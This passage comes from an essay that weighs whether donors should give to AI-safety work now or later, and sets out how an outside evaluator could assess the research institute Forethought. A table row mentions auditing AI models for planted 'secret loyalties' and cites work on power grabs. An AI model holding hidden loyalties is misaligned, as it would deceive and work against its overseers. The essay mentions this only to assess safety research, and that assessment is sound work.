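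Zvi Mowshowitz objected much more strongly, in remarks that a reader quoted under Carol N's post. He thought that by the time donors spent their savings, people would be dead, would already have lost, or would be winning with plenty of money available, and that investing in AI could speed up the problem. Carol N replied that MacAskill's advice makes more sense given his view that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. A donor who cares most about which of those futures people choose has more reason to save money for the period when they choose.

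However, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities will disappear before superintelligence can help, which counts against waiting to give. A donor who wants limits on military AI set before armies automate has to fund that work before then. MacAskill partly allows for this. He thinks donors should fund the good opportunities available now, perhaps with hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that spending to prepare for later giving may be best of all. He and Davidson also thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors.

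Manifund distributes grants, so it benefits when donors spend now. MacAskill's advice could cost groups like his own some donations, which is a reason to think it sincere. Saving is reasonable for money that has no good use before 2030, but it is a poor reason to turn down an organisation that needs three years to become useful. If large donors followed the 5% figure and it was wrong, Forethought's biggest effect so far could be a shortage of money for safety work in the years when that money was most needed.

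### What an outside judge could check

An independent evaluator could learn a good deal without measuring the risk of catastrophe directly.

| Evidence | Example from Forethought's work | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts | Parrack and Moorhouse thought data centres in orbit were unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030 | Several large ones are running by 2029 |
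| Adopted policies | Torges wants laws to limit how much autonomous force one person can command | Legislators pass such a law, but its drafters never used his work |
| Safeguards traceable to a paper | Companies could audit their models for secret loyalties | The audits miss loyalties that testers have planted |
| Changes of mind | Readers of the coups paper might give power grabs a higher priority | Similar people who have not read it change their priorities just as much |

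Forecasts are the easiest to score, but many of Forethought's are too distant or conditional to be scored soon. An estimated 10% chance of a coup over 30 years cannot be tested this decade, and a single outcome cannot refute a 60% forecast. The AI Futures Project is easier to judge because it publishes many short-range predictions and grades them. In August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz found in *AI #181* that its predictions for that year had mostly come true. Forethought could derive similar predictions from its models, such as how much AI will speed up research at a leading company by a given date.

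To judge an institute's influence on policies and safeguards, the evaluator would need to know what would have happened without its work. They could compare early drafts with the final text and ask the people responsible, in confidence, where each idea came from. An AI company could let the evaluator confirm that Forethought's advice changed a decision without revealing what the decision was.

Forethought could run a proper experiment to test whether a paper changes minds. It could choose 200 officials and company staff who have not read a new paper, send it to a random half, and ask all 200 three months later what they are working on. If 15 of those sent the paper and five of the others had begun work on the problem it discusses, the paper would probably have led about ten people to do so.

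Serhat also asked what findings would persuade Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Forethought could answer before the evidence arrives. For example, Davidson could say how small the gains from adding AI researchers without adding chips would have to be for him to give up on the idea of a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment with computing budgets could then show whether the gains are that small.
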